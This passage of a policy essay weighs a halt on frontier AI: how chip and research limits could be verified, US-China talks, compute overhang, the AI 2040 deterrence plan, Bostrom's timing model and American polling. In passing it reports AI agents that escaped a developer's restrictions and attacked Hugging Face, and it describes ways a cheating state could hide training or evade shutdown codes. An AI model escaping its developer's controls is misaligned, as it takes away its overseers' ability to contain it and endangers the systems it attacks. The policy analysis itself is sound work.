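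None of these methods fully separates permitted work from forbidden work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the best ones to adjust its weights. Producing the attempts looks just like serving customers, and the operator could take them to a hidden site and adjust the weights there. An approved model can also help researchers design better algorithms, which would look like any other programming work. A halt that allowed today's most capable models to keep running would therefore leave part of recursive self-improvement unchecked unless inspectors also monitored what people used the models for.

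### Hidden research and enforcement

Research on algorithms is the hardest activity to verify, because it needs so few chips that a government could hide it from foreign inspectors. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because the halt would leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments.

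To be highly confident that no such project existed, governments would have to watch researchers and small computers all over the world. Carlsmith finds this surveillance much more frightening than monitoring chips. He thinks a large coalition that monitored compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody would build and deploy a world-ending AI, and could tighten its compute limits as algorithms improved. But he thinks the difficulty of policing research could make a halt lasting decades unworkable.

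Verification only has to catch cheating before it produces a decisive lead. If A discovers B's secret project after two months and can restart its own work immediately, B gains roughly two months. That lead might let B win outright if superintelligence was only two months away when the halt began. An earlier agreement therefore gives inspectors more time to find violations.

A country that has agreed to a halt could still expel the inspectors and rebuild its training sites. Other governments could respond with sanctions, but Carlsmith thinks they might also need to threaten cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. Each side could agree to put its approved data centres where the other could destroy them. Such threats might make both sides more willing to trust the agreement, but carrying one out could start a war between great powers. He also discusses a proposal by Hendrycks and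 colleagues in which countries without a treaty restrain each other by threatening to sabotage frontier projects. He thinks this would be dangerously unstable, partly because it would stop working once a country could defend itself.

### Amodei's four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay, as summarised by Parekh, sets out four levels of agreement with China. The least demanding is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he considers feasible. The second is testing before release through a global standards body, but he thinks it would be hard to give that body any power of enforcement. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT nuclear agreements, is "just on the edge of possible". He thinks a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

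In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published in August, James Lewis (2026) dismissed calls for even a ban on AI for biological weapons as disconnected from reality. Governments may be willing to sign one, since an engineered epidemic could easily spread to the country that started it. Checking compliance would be difficult, because a weapons programme needs only a laboratory and access to a capable model. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

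The speed limit may have the same weakness as SALT. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries went on to add warheads. An AI agreement that limited chips but could not check algorithms would similarly encourage each side to improve its algorithms.

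Amodei's ordering reflects what governments might accept more than what inspectors could check. A full pause would require the most from governments, but it would be easier to verify than a speed limit because inspectors would only have to look for forbidden work. To enforce a speed limit, they would have to measure progress inside each laboratory, which would require seeing research that neither country wants to share.

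Amodei's wish to keep the American lead as large as possible could also make an agreement less attractive to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. In the two-country game, this threat makes rushing less valuable to China and a fairer share of the benefits would make holding back more valuable, but an offer that only froze the present ranking would do neither.

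### Chinese responses

The Fudan analysis responds to Anthropic's June report, which raised the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and is sceptical of both the company and the idea. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before it published the report, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. It released Fable 5 five days after the report. Fudan University suggests that the safety message helped Anthropic's brand, and that a pause could protect its position by making it harder for new companies to enter the market.

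Anthropic had said that a pause would work only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and the halt could be verified. A Chinese company that suspects Anthropic of wanting a pause to preserve its lead has little reason to join, though that suspicion doesn't settle whether a pause would reduce risk.

Fudan's analysis is stronger on verification. Anthropic had cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, while admitting that AI would be harder. Fudan's analysis replies that missile technology changed slowly, whereas AI companies update their models within weeks or months, so AI could advance several generations before negotiators finished. It adds that training can take place secretly in private data centres and that no independent body exists to inspect it. Negotiators could partly avoid the problem of speed by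 limiting chips and training runs rather than particular models. The analysis also argues that thousands of start-ups and academic laboratories make full coverage impossible. This objection is stronger against a ban on all research than against a limit on frontier training, which few of these groups can afford.

Neither the White House nor the Chinese government took up Amodei's September call for slower progress. Parekh describes Washington and Beijing as "both handing the brake back to the companies".

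### The Trump-Xi talks

Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss loss of control of AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development. It thought recent incidents had made the talks urgent, though it did not expect a treaty.

The visit produced a more modest result. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The channel could help if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, since the first country's government could explain that it had not ordered the attack, but it does not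 let either government check what the other is developing.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it. Inspectors would need a definition before they could enforce any limit on superintelligence.

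EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control. In Shenzhen, then, the American president rejected international rules, although many arguments against a halt assume that China would be the one to refuse. Xi's appeal is still weak evidence that China would stop, because safety coordination can mean much less than a halt, and China, which is behind in chips, has more to gain from cooperation.

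The clearest result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement restricts the military use of AI, not its development, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a human had really made a decision or had just approved a machine's proposal.

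Chips remained the main dispute. The United States had tightened its export restrictions just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the two countries' improved relations. The restrictions also give the United States its strongest bargaining position in any talks about pace, because it could offer to relax them in return for inspections. So far the governments have announced no such exchange, and unless the "minimum guardrails" turn out to contain one, they have not reached an agreement at any of Amodei's four levels.

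## What builds up during a halt and what happens when it ends

In 2023 Belrose also objected that AI might advance dangerously fast once a pause ended. Chips and training methods would keep improving during the halt, and capabilities would jump when developers used all the improvements at once. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help align the next one. After a jump, the new model might be far beyond anything they had tested.

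### Growth in chips and algorithms

Belrose estimated the overhang from chips alone. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Most proposals at the time, including FLI's letter, would have let chip research continue.

Today's growth rates are much higher. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to get the same result a year later. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold annual growth in what researchers call effective compute,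 or 225-fold over two years. The one-year growth is almost as much as Belrose expected from chips in ten years.

Epoch AI's figure is only loosely comparable with Belrose's, because Belrose measured what a dollar buys, while Epoch AI's figure also rises when companies spend more. Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply chip sales by about 9,500, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. These rates are therefore more useful for estimating the effect of a one- or two-year halt than a decade-long one.

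More chips also make existing models more useful, because a company can run more copies or let each one try more approaches to a problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. A halt that covered only training would still let companies use all of this capacity.

### How a compute cap loosens

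If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a training run at a fixed compute cap would achieve as much after two years as a run 36 times as large would have when the cap began. To keep MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 3 × 10²² by then.

The effect on small, unmonitored groups of chips is just as large. At first, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would need about four years to complete a training run at the draft's ceiling. The table shows how long they would need to match that run as algorithms improved. Its middle column uses the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite.

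| Time since the cap began | Threefold gains a year | Sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 5 months | 40 days |
| 3 years | 54 days | 1 week |

The sixfold column is probably a high estimate for a halt that also restricted research and investment. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some methods bring large gains only in large training runs, which the cap would forbid. One reader of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a long slowdown, estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a halt halved the pace of research progress, the cap would be 6 times looser after two years instead of 36 times.

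AI could counteract this. If companies could still use their best models to design algorithms, progress might continue at the same rate as before or speed up. Regulators could not safely ignore this possibility, because Kaplan's December paper attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms.

### Pauses in other technologies

If overhangs were common, we should find examples of other technologies catching up suddenly after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The author looked for steady growth, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by better inputs. None of the graphs clearly fitted this pattern.

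The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend before stalling again. Few people were trying to break the record, and with more money at stake somebody might have built a jet car sooner.

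Progress in optical cables paused and then returned fully to trend, which looked more like an overhang, but the pause occurred because the next generation of cables needed three separate technical advances at once. Alcohol was a promising case because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933, while factories everywhere were becoming more efficient. The author could not find comparable production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

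In a LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one reader proposed warships as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and aircraft kept improving while it was in force. During the Second World War the United States then built 141 aircraft carriers and only 10 battleships. Another reader replied that the United States would never have had that many carriers in 1945 without the war. The study's author looked into the case and found signs of an overhang in the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. The author also concluded that no data on the size of navies in that period were accurate to within a factor of two.

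The study gives more evidence about how often halts end completely than about what happens afterward. Very few governments have stopped a strategically important technology and later allowed it again without restrictions. One explanation AI Impacts offers for the lack of examples is that temporary bans tend to last or leave stricter rules behind. If that is why overhangs are rare, people who fear a sudden jump should be less worried, while those who, like Barnett, fear a halt that never ends should be more worried. The Soviet nuclear tests after 1961 may be a closer precedent than any in the study, since weapons designers had kept working through the moratorium.

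### Investment during a halt

The calculation of a 225-fold overhang assumes that people would keep investing in chips and algorithms they could not fully use. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would reduce investment in nearly everything a developer needs, from chip factories and research to the software that coordinates large training runs, and that fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to be done in sequence, so developers could not do it all in the first month after the halt.

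AI Impacts similarly argues that restricting AI would probably slow chip development, because AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Investors might move their money elsewhere during a temporary ban because they could not be sure it would end. They could return quickly once it did, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to replace.

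The drop in investment would depend on the rule. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so chipmakers would keep many of their customers if governments halted only frontier training. In the pause the AI Futures Project describes, companies keep earning revenue from customers, which would give them a reason to buy more chips. They could switch those chips to training as soon as the pause ended.

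How much companies prepare for the end of a halt also depends on when they expect it to end. A company that knows training will resume in six months has a strong reason to prepare. If the halt ends only when a safety condition is met, which may never happen, the preparation could be wasted. An overhang would therefore probably build up fastest during a short halt with a fixed end date, although a short halt also leaves less time for it to grow.

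### A smaller benefit or a net harm

An overhang can make a halt less useful without making it harmful. If developers catch up so quickly that a two-year halt delays dangerous AI by only one year, the halt has still gained a year. To show that the halt is harmful, critics also have to show that this year is worth less than what researchers lose by having less time with stronger models.

In a hypothetical case, suppose dangerous AI is two years away, and a year of safety research on the stronger models built in that time is worth *v* years of research on today's models. Without a halt, researchers do the equivalent of 2*v* years of research on today's models. With a two-year halt, they first do two years of research on today's models. Development then resumes and takes *t* years to reach the dangerous level, which adds the equivalent of *t* × *v* years. The halt helps if 2 + *t* × *v* is greater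 than 2*v*.

If stronger models make research twice as productive (*v* = 2), the halt helps as long as development takes more than one year after it ends. If they make research four times as productive, the halt helps only if development takes more than 18 months. If development takes only six months, the halt does harm whenever *v* is above about 1.3. The overhang argument therefore succeeds only if developers catch up quickly and research on today's models is much less productive than research on later ones.

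*Against “argument from overhang risk”* doubts that developers could use up a large overhang within months. It also says the overhang argument assumes we know when AI becomes dangerous. If that happens earlier than expected, the strong models that researchers hoped to study would already be dangerous, and delaying them would be more valuable. The overhang argument also leaves out the security work that companies could do during a halt.

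A sudden jump could harm society in other ways. Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, thinks that trying to stop its spread makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". People would have less time to get used to each new ability or build defences against its misuse. But a halt would also give people time to adapt to today's AI. The summary of Kokotajlo's views in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with him, suggests that today's AI would transform the world as much as the internet did over 20 years even if it never improved. People could not, however, practise with models that did not yet exist.

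### How a halt might end

Governments could avoid a sudden jump by lifting restrictions gradually. Suppose a two-year halt has left the full 225-fold overhang, and regulators then let effective compute grow 30-fold a year, twice the old rate. Developers would halve the gap between them and the old trend each year. Since 225 is a little less than 2⁸, they would need almost eight years to catch up.

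Belrose accepted that a gradual return would reduce the danger but pointed out that AI would still improve faster than normal during that period. Belrose also doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule. Companies with idle chips would press for faster approval, and governments would feel the same pressure if countries outside the agreement were catching up. The regulator would also need a good measure of capability, and proposals to pace AI already face this problem.

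In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander worries more that an agreement would collapse before anyone lifted it. He notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Rivals could also no longer check on each other once a university's computers could train a dangerous model. He therefore thinks governments should plan to get what they need from a halt within a decade or two.

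A collapse would be the worst way for a halt to end. Developers would have the whole overhang available, with no schedule for using it. Each country would also have reason to fear that its rival had already started.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They forbid rapid AI self-improvement and restrict new algorithms, but let the number of AI chips grow enormously. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and large numbers of AIs at that level then work on alignment.

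This plan deliberately creates an overhang of chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

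Algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies could research new ones but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately use all the forbidden ones.

The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the compute they had before it. Kokotajlo suggests that each country's chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. The countries could also build their new data centres where the other could reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Seizing a site in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one outside Washington.

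For this to work, a country has to notice a violation and act within days. Davidson fears that even a few days could be too long, because an intelligence explosion might already have finished by then. A country that planned to cheat could also disable the shutdown codes, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its best model elsewhere before it lost the data centres.

Davidson worries most that the other country would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation. Under the AI 2040 plan, a country that destroyed its rival's data centres to enforce the deal would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the rival could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the economy. Leaving everything intact and joining the race could look much less damaging.

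China would have a further reason to hesitate before enforcing the deal. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's AI compute and China has 20%. Both also store some chips that the other cannot destroy, divided in the proportions from before the deal, when the United States had 80% of the compute and China had 8%. Enforcement would leave only the stored chips, so China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

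Davidson suggests that countries could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if the systems detected a violation. That might make the threat more credible, but governments would have to let AI make a decision that could start a war, before anyone had shown that it could be trusted to do so. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes the stalemate over compute in detail but has no procedures for making decisions.

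Kokotajlo replies that destroying compute is meant to be extremely costly, so that countries do it only to prevent something worse, not over a trade dispute. He concedes that a country might start building superintelligence and that nobody would be willing to stop it. He thinks even that outcome would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several years of slower AI development in which to prepare, and other governments would presumably have judged the danger bearable. This reply is weaker if governments misjudge the danger, which Kokotajlo names as his main concern about the plan.

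### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Davidson would rather start by banning new AI chips and chip factories, and let algorithms improve slowly. If the agreement then collapsed, nobody would have a huge stock of chips ready to use, and building one would take a long time. The choice would also be easier to reverse, because governments could later allow factories to make more chips but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. One commenter on AI 2040 thought that heavy restrictions on compute supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

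Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but sees advantages in having more chips, partly because governments can destroy chips but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also expects larger versions of familiar models to be less risky than new designs, which might break the methods used to control current models. Extra chips could also make it practical to use safer but less efficient AI, such as models that reason in readable text, even when a rival design whose reasoning people cannot read needs only a tenth of the compute.

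Neither limiting chips nor limiting algorithms removes the overhang entirely. If governments limit chips, improved algorithms can still leak to secret projects, and a hidden stock of chips becomes more valuable because everyone else has fewer. Davidson proposes favouring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, which secret projects would not have. If governments limit algorithms instead, they have to stop researchers from finding or using better ones throughout the halt, while the number of chips that could run them keeps growing.

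## The costs of a halt and of enforcing it

A halt would cause harm even if every country joined and nobody cheated. People would wait longer for any benefits the halted AI could have brought, and some would die before those benefits arrived. Whoever enforced the halt would also control chips that much of the economy depends on, and could abuse that control.

### Bostrom's model of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom asks how much AI risk would be worth accepting if the only aim were to give people alive today the longest and best lives.

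Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, average remaining life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

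Bostrom then adds the option of waiting. Suppose the risk of disaster is *p* today and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *r*. People die at a rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 a year afterwards. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best not to wait at all.

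If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. In the first year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die. The risk falls from 20% to 18%, so the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, which is also a relative gain of 2.5%. The loss and the gain almost cancel, and the gain shrinks in later years. The formula gives a wait of eight months, which adds less than one year to an average life expectancy of 1,120 years.

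At the same rate of safety progress, a 50% risk justifies waiting 9.4 years, while a 5% risk justifies no wait. The best wait is shorter when progress is very fast or very slow. At a 50% risk, it is about four years if research halves the risk every year, because the risk soon becomes small. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile.

The results also depend on what people value. In the 20% case, the best wait grows to 2.6 years if people discount each later year of life by 3%. It drops to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and returns to about a year if people dislike gambling with their lives.

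Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. This advice comes from a version of his model in which safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20% and developers would normally need five years to build the system. The best plan would be to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

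These rates are illustrative, and the advice depends on them. The model also includes no risk of disaster during the final pause, when a developer would be keeping a finished superintelligence in-house. That looks optimistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a developer's own restrictions.

### The death rate and future generations

Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive will die decades from now. Carlsmith uses 0.75% and thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait in the 20% case is about 11 years instead of eight months. The rate would rise as today's population aged, but even at 1% the best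 wait is more than eight years.

The model also leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that the simplest version treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. In the second case, the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold is only a condition for life expectancy to rise, and does not make such a risk acceptable.

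The same reader also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% case, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 more. The sacrifice lengthened the wait by at least four years in every case Bostrom listed for the basic model.

Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when the whole human future is at stake. If the aim is humanity's survival, his 0.1% annual risk of some other existential catastrophe replaces the individual death rate. In the 20% case, it is then worth waiting about 28 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to 1% and another year of research would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points.

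| What the calculation counts | Best wait | Remaining AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans of people now alive, 2.5% dying each year | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with 0.75% dying each year | 11 years | 6% |
| Lifespans at 2.5%, with 10% given up for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% annual risk from other causes | 28 years | 1% |

Every row assumes that researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, but they are unlikely to keep doing so for 28 years. Carlsmith himself argues for a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer.

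Even if the goal is humanity's survival, the best plan can involve some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to build superintelligence sooner, and humanity would lose some of the benefit of those techniques.

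Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. That figure assumes a vast number of future lives count as much as present ones. Barnett rejects this reasoning partly because it treats living people as replaceable. Barnett also asks why people who think human values are fragile would expect those values to survive millions of years of cultural change.

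### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model replaces what people want with an estimate of what would benefit them. Most people would probably find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. Many also care about their grandchildren, or about humanity continuing after them. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

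Bostrom answered similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion by saying that the interests of people now alive are only one part of a fuller moral view. He also thinks that governments do much more for their current citizens than for distant generations. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a calculation that covers only part of the moral view cannot settle how long a halt should last.

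Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also questioned whether everyone would get the longer life. If only a few thousand billionaires could afford the treatments, average life expectancy would hardly change. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners could let them dominate everyone else forever, which some people would consider worse than death. Other readers thought medical research might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that such advances would justify longer waits, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

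### Control of the world's chips

Belrose and Barnett both warned in 2023 that a global authority strong enough to enforce a halt could become a permanent tyranny. Barnett's argument starts with the incentive to cheat, since a country that broke the halt could become enormously rich. He points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though the rewards for being one are much smaller.

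Enforcement would also become harder every year. Barnett estimated that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. Computing prices have halved every two to three years, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, prices would return to their old level in about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and researchers can often develop them through small experiments and publish them online. Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide police state that restricted what researchers could publish.

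thedavidsj, a former adviser to the US government on chip export controls, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that AI chips are harder to control than uranium. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can keep it out of bombs without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so enforcers would have to monitor the users. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to detect dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

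The author thinks strict control of the world's chips would probably create more danger than it removed, especially while many democracies are weakening. A permanent dictatorship could cause enough suffering to be worse than extinction. The author still accepts some export controls and rules that make companies check who their customers are.

A supporter of a pause replied to Bostrom that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. Chemicals are a better comparison than uranium because many have ordinary uses, as data centres do. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare the plants that make it in large quantities, and inspectors can visit them.

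This reply works well for a rule on the largest data centres, which belong to a small number of companies. It works less well for MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips, which would affect many universities and small firms, and hardly at all for a ban on research. Unlike a small amount of phosgene, a small cluster of chips also becomes more dangerous over time, as algorithms improve. The risk of tyranny therefore depends on how far the rules have to extend beyond the largest data centres, and they have to extend further in a longer halt.

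### Power without a halt

Unrestrained AI development could also lead to tyranny. The company or government that built superintelligence first might gain overwhelming military and economic power, and would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and workers. Carlsmith notes that a halt could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances before anyone had such power.

But countries might not use the time that way. Carlsmith observes that safety research rarely goes backwards during a pause, while concentration of power could easily get worse. Bostrom argues that if a moratorium exempted national security, AI work would move from companies to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

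How much power a government gains by enforcing a halt depends on the form of enforcement. Carlsmith points out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and aircraft makers still compete. A national AI regulator could work the same way and would gain much less power than a government that built the AI itself. A neutral referee is harder to find between countries, so governments might merge their AI projects or let the strongest country impose a halt by force. Carlsmith worries most about plans of this kind, even when a democracy is in charge. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date.

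Nobody has a good estimate of how much a halt would concentrate power, or of how much continued AI development would. An argument that a halt would concentrate power is incomplete unless it also accounts for how much power AI companies and governments would gain without one.

### Temporary pauses, indefinite halts and abolition

The objections are weakest against a pause of a year or two with an achievable exit condition. About 62 million people would die in each year of delay, although a superintelligence could not have saved all of them, since new treatments take time to reach patients. Many of Bostrom's own calculations support such a pause, but he would start it late, once the capability exists. Governments could enforce it mainly through large data centres, so it would not need the surveillance that Barnett describes.

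The main worry about such a pause is that it might not end. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions with no predictable end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A pause would also become permanent if lifting it required something nobody can provide, such as proof that a model will never deceive people.

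Bostrom describes another way a pause could become indefinite. Each time it came up for renewal, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were young and healthy. Competition would normally end this, but a single world authority would have no competitors. He therefore prefers a pause by the leading developer that ends when a rival catches up. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither were ahead.

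Both objections apply in full to an indefinite halt, because deaths from the delay keep accumulating and enforcement has to reach smaller and smaller computers. Its supporters can reply that governments could still lift it if the evidence changed. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Abolition means deciding never to build superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill proposes a permanent ban of this kind, though a later Congress could repeal it. In Bostrom's basic model, abolition is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research can hardly reduce it. For anyone who expects research to make superintelligence safe eventually, a long delay is better than abolition.

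The case for abolition is stronger if people can get most of the benefits of superintelligence in other ways. Aguirre proposes AI tools that would not combine high capability with generality and autonomy, and hopes they could do much of what people want from superintelligence. People who don't want to live for centuries would also lose less from abolition. Carlsmith thinks abolition would sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre expects, and that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that abolition is a real option, because no restriction is likely to hold forever.

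### The ability to stop

Carlsmith accepts that restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian countries an advantage, provoke a political backlash, or leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. He thinks these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remained. He still supports "building the brakes", meaning giving humanity the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that it must.

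Bostrom's plan, in which a developer moves quickly towards superintelligence and then pauses, also requires a way to halt development. The developer could pause only while it was ahead, unless its rivals could also stop. People who disagree about whether to halt now could therefore still agree to prepare for a halt.

But preparing for a halt can create some of the power that thedavidsj fears, even if nobody ever orders one. A government that can switch off every large data centre in the world could use that ability against its opponents. Chip records, outside evaluators and a national licensing law carry less of this risk and would also help with a short pause, so they are a reasonable place to start.

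## What surveys show about AI risk and support for restrictions

Restricting AI would require legislators to pass a law and voters to put up with its drawbacks. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in several surveys about two-thirds have supported a pause. It is less clear how firmly they hold these views, what they would give up for a pause, and how many would vote on the issue.

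### American opinion in autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, which accounts for sampling error but not for the effects of question wording.

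AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

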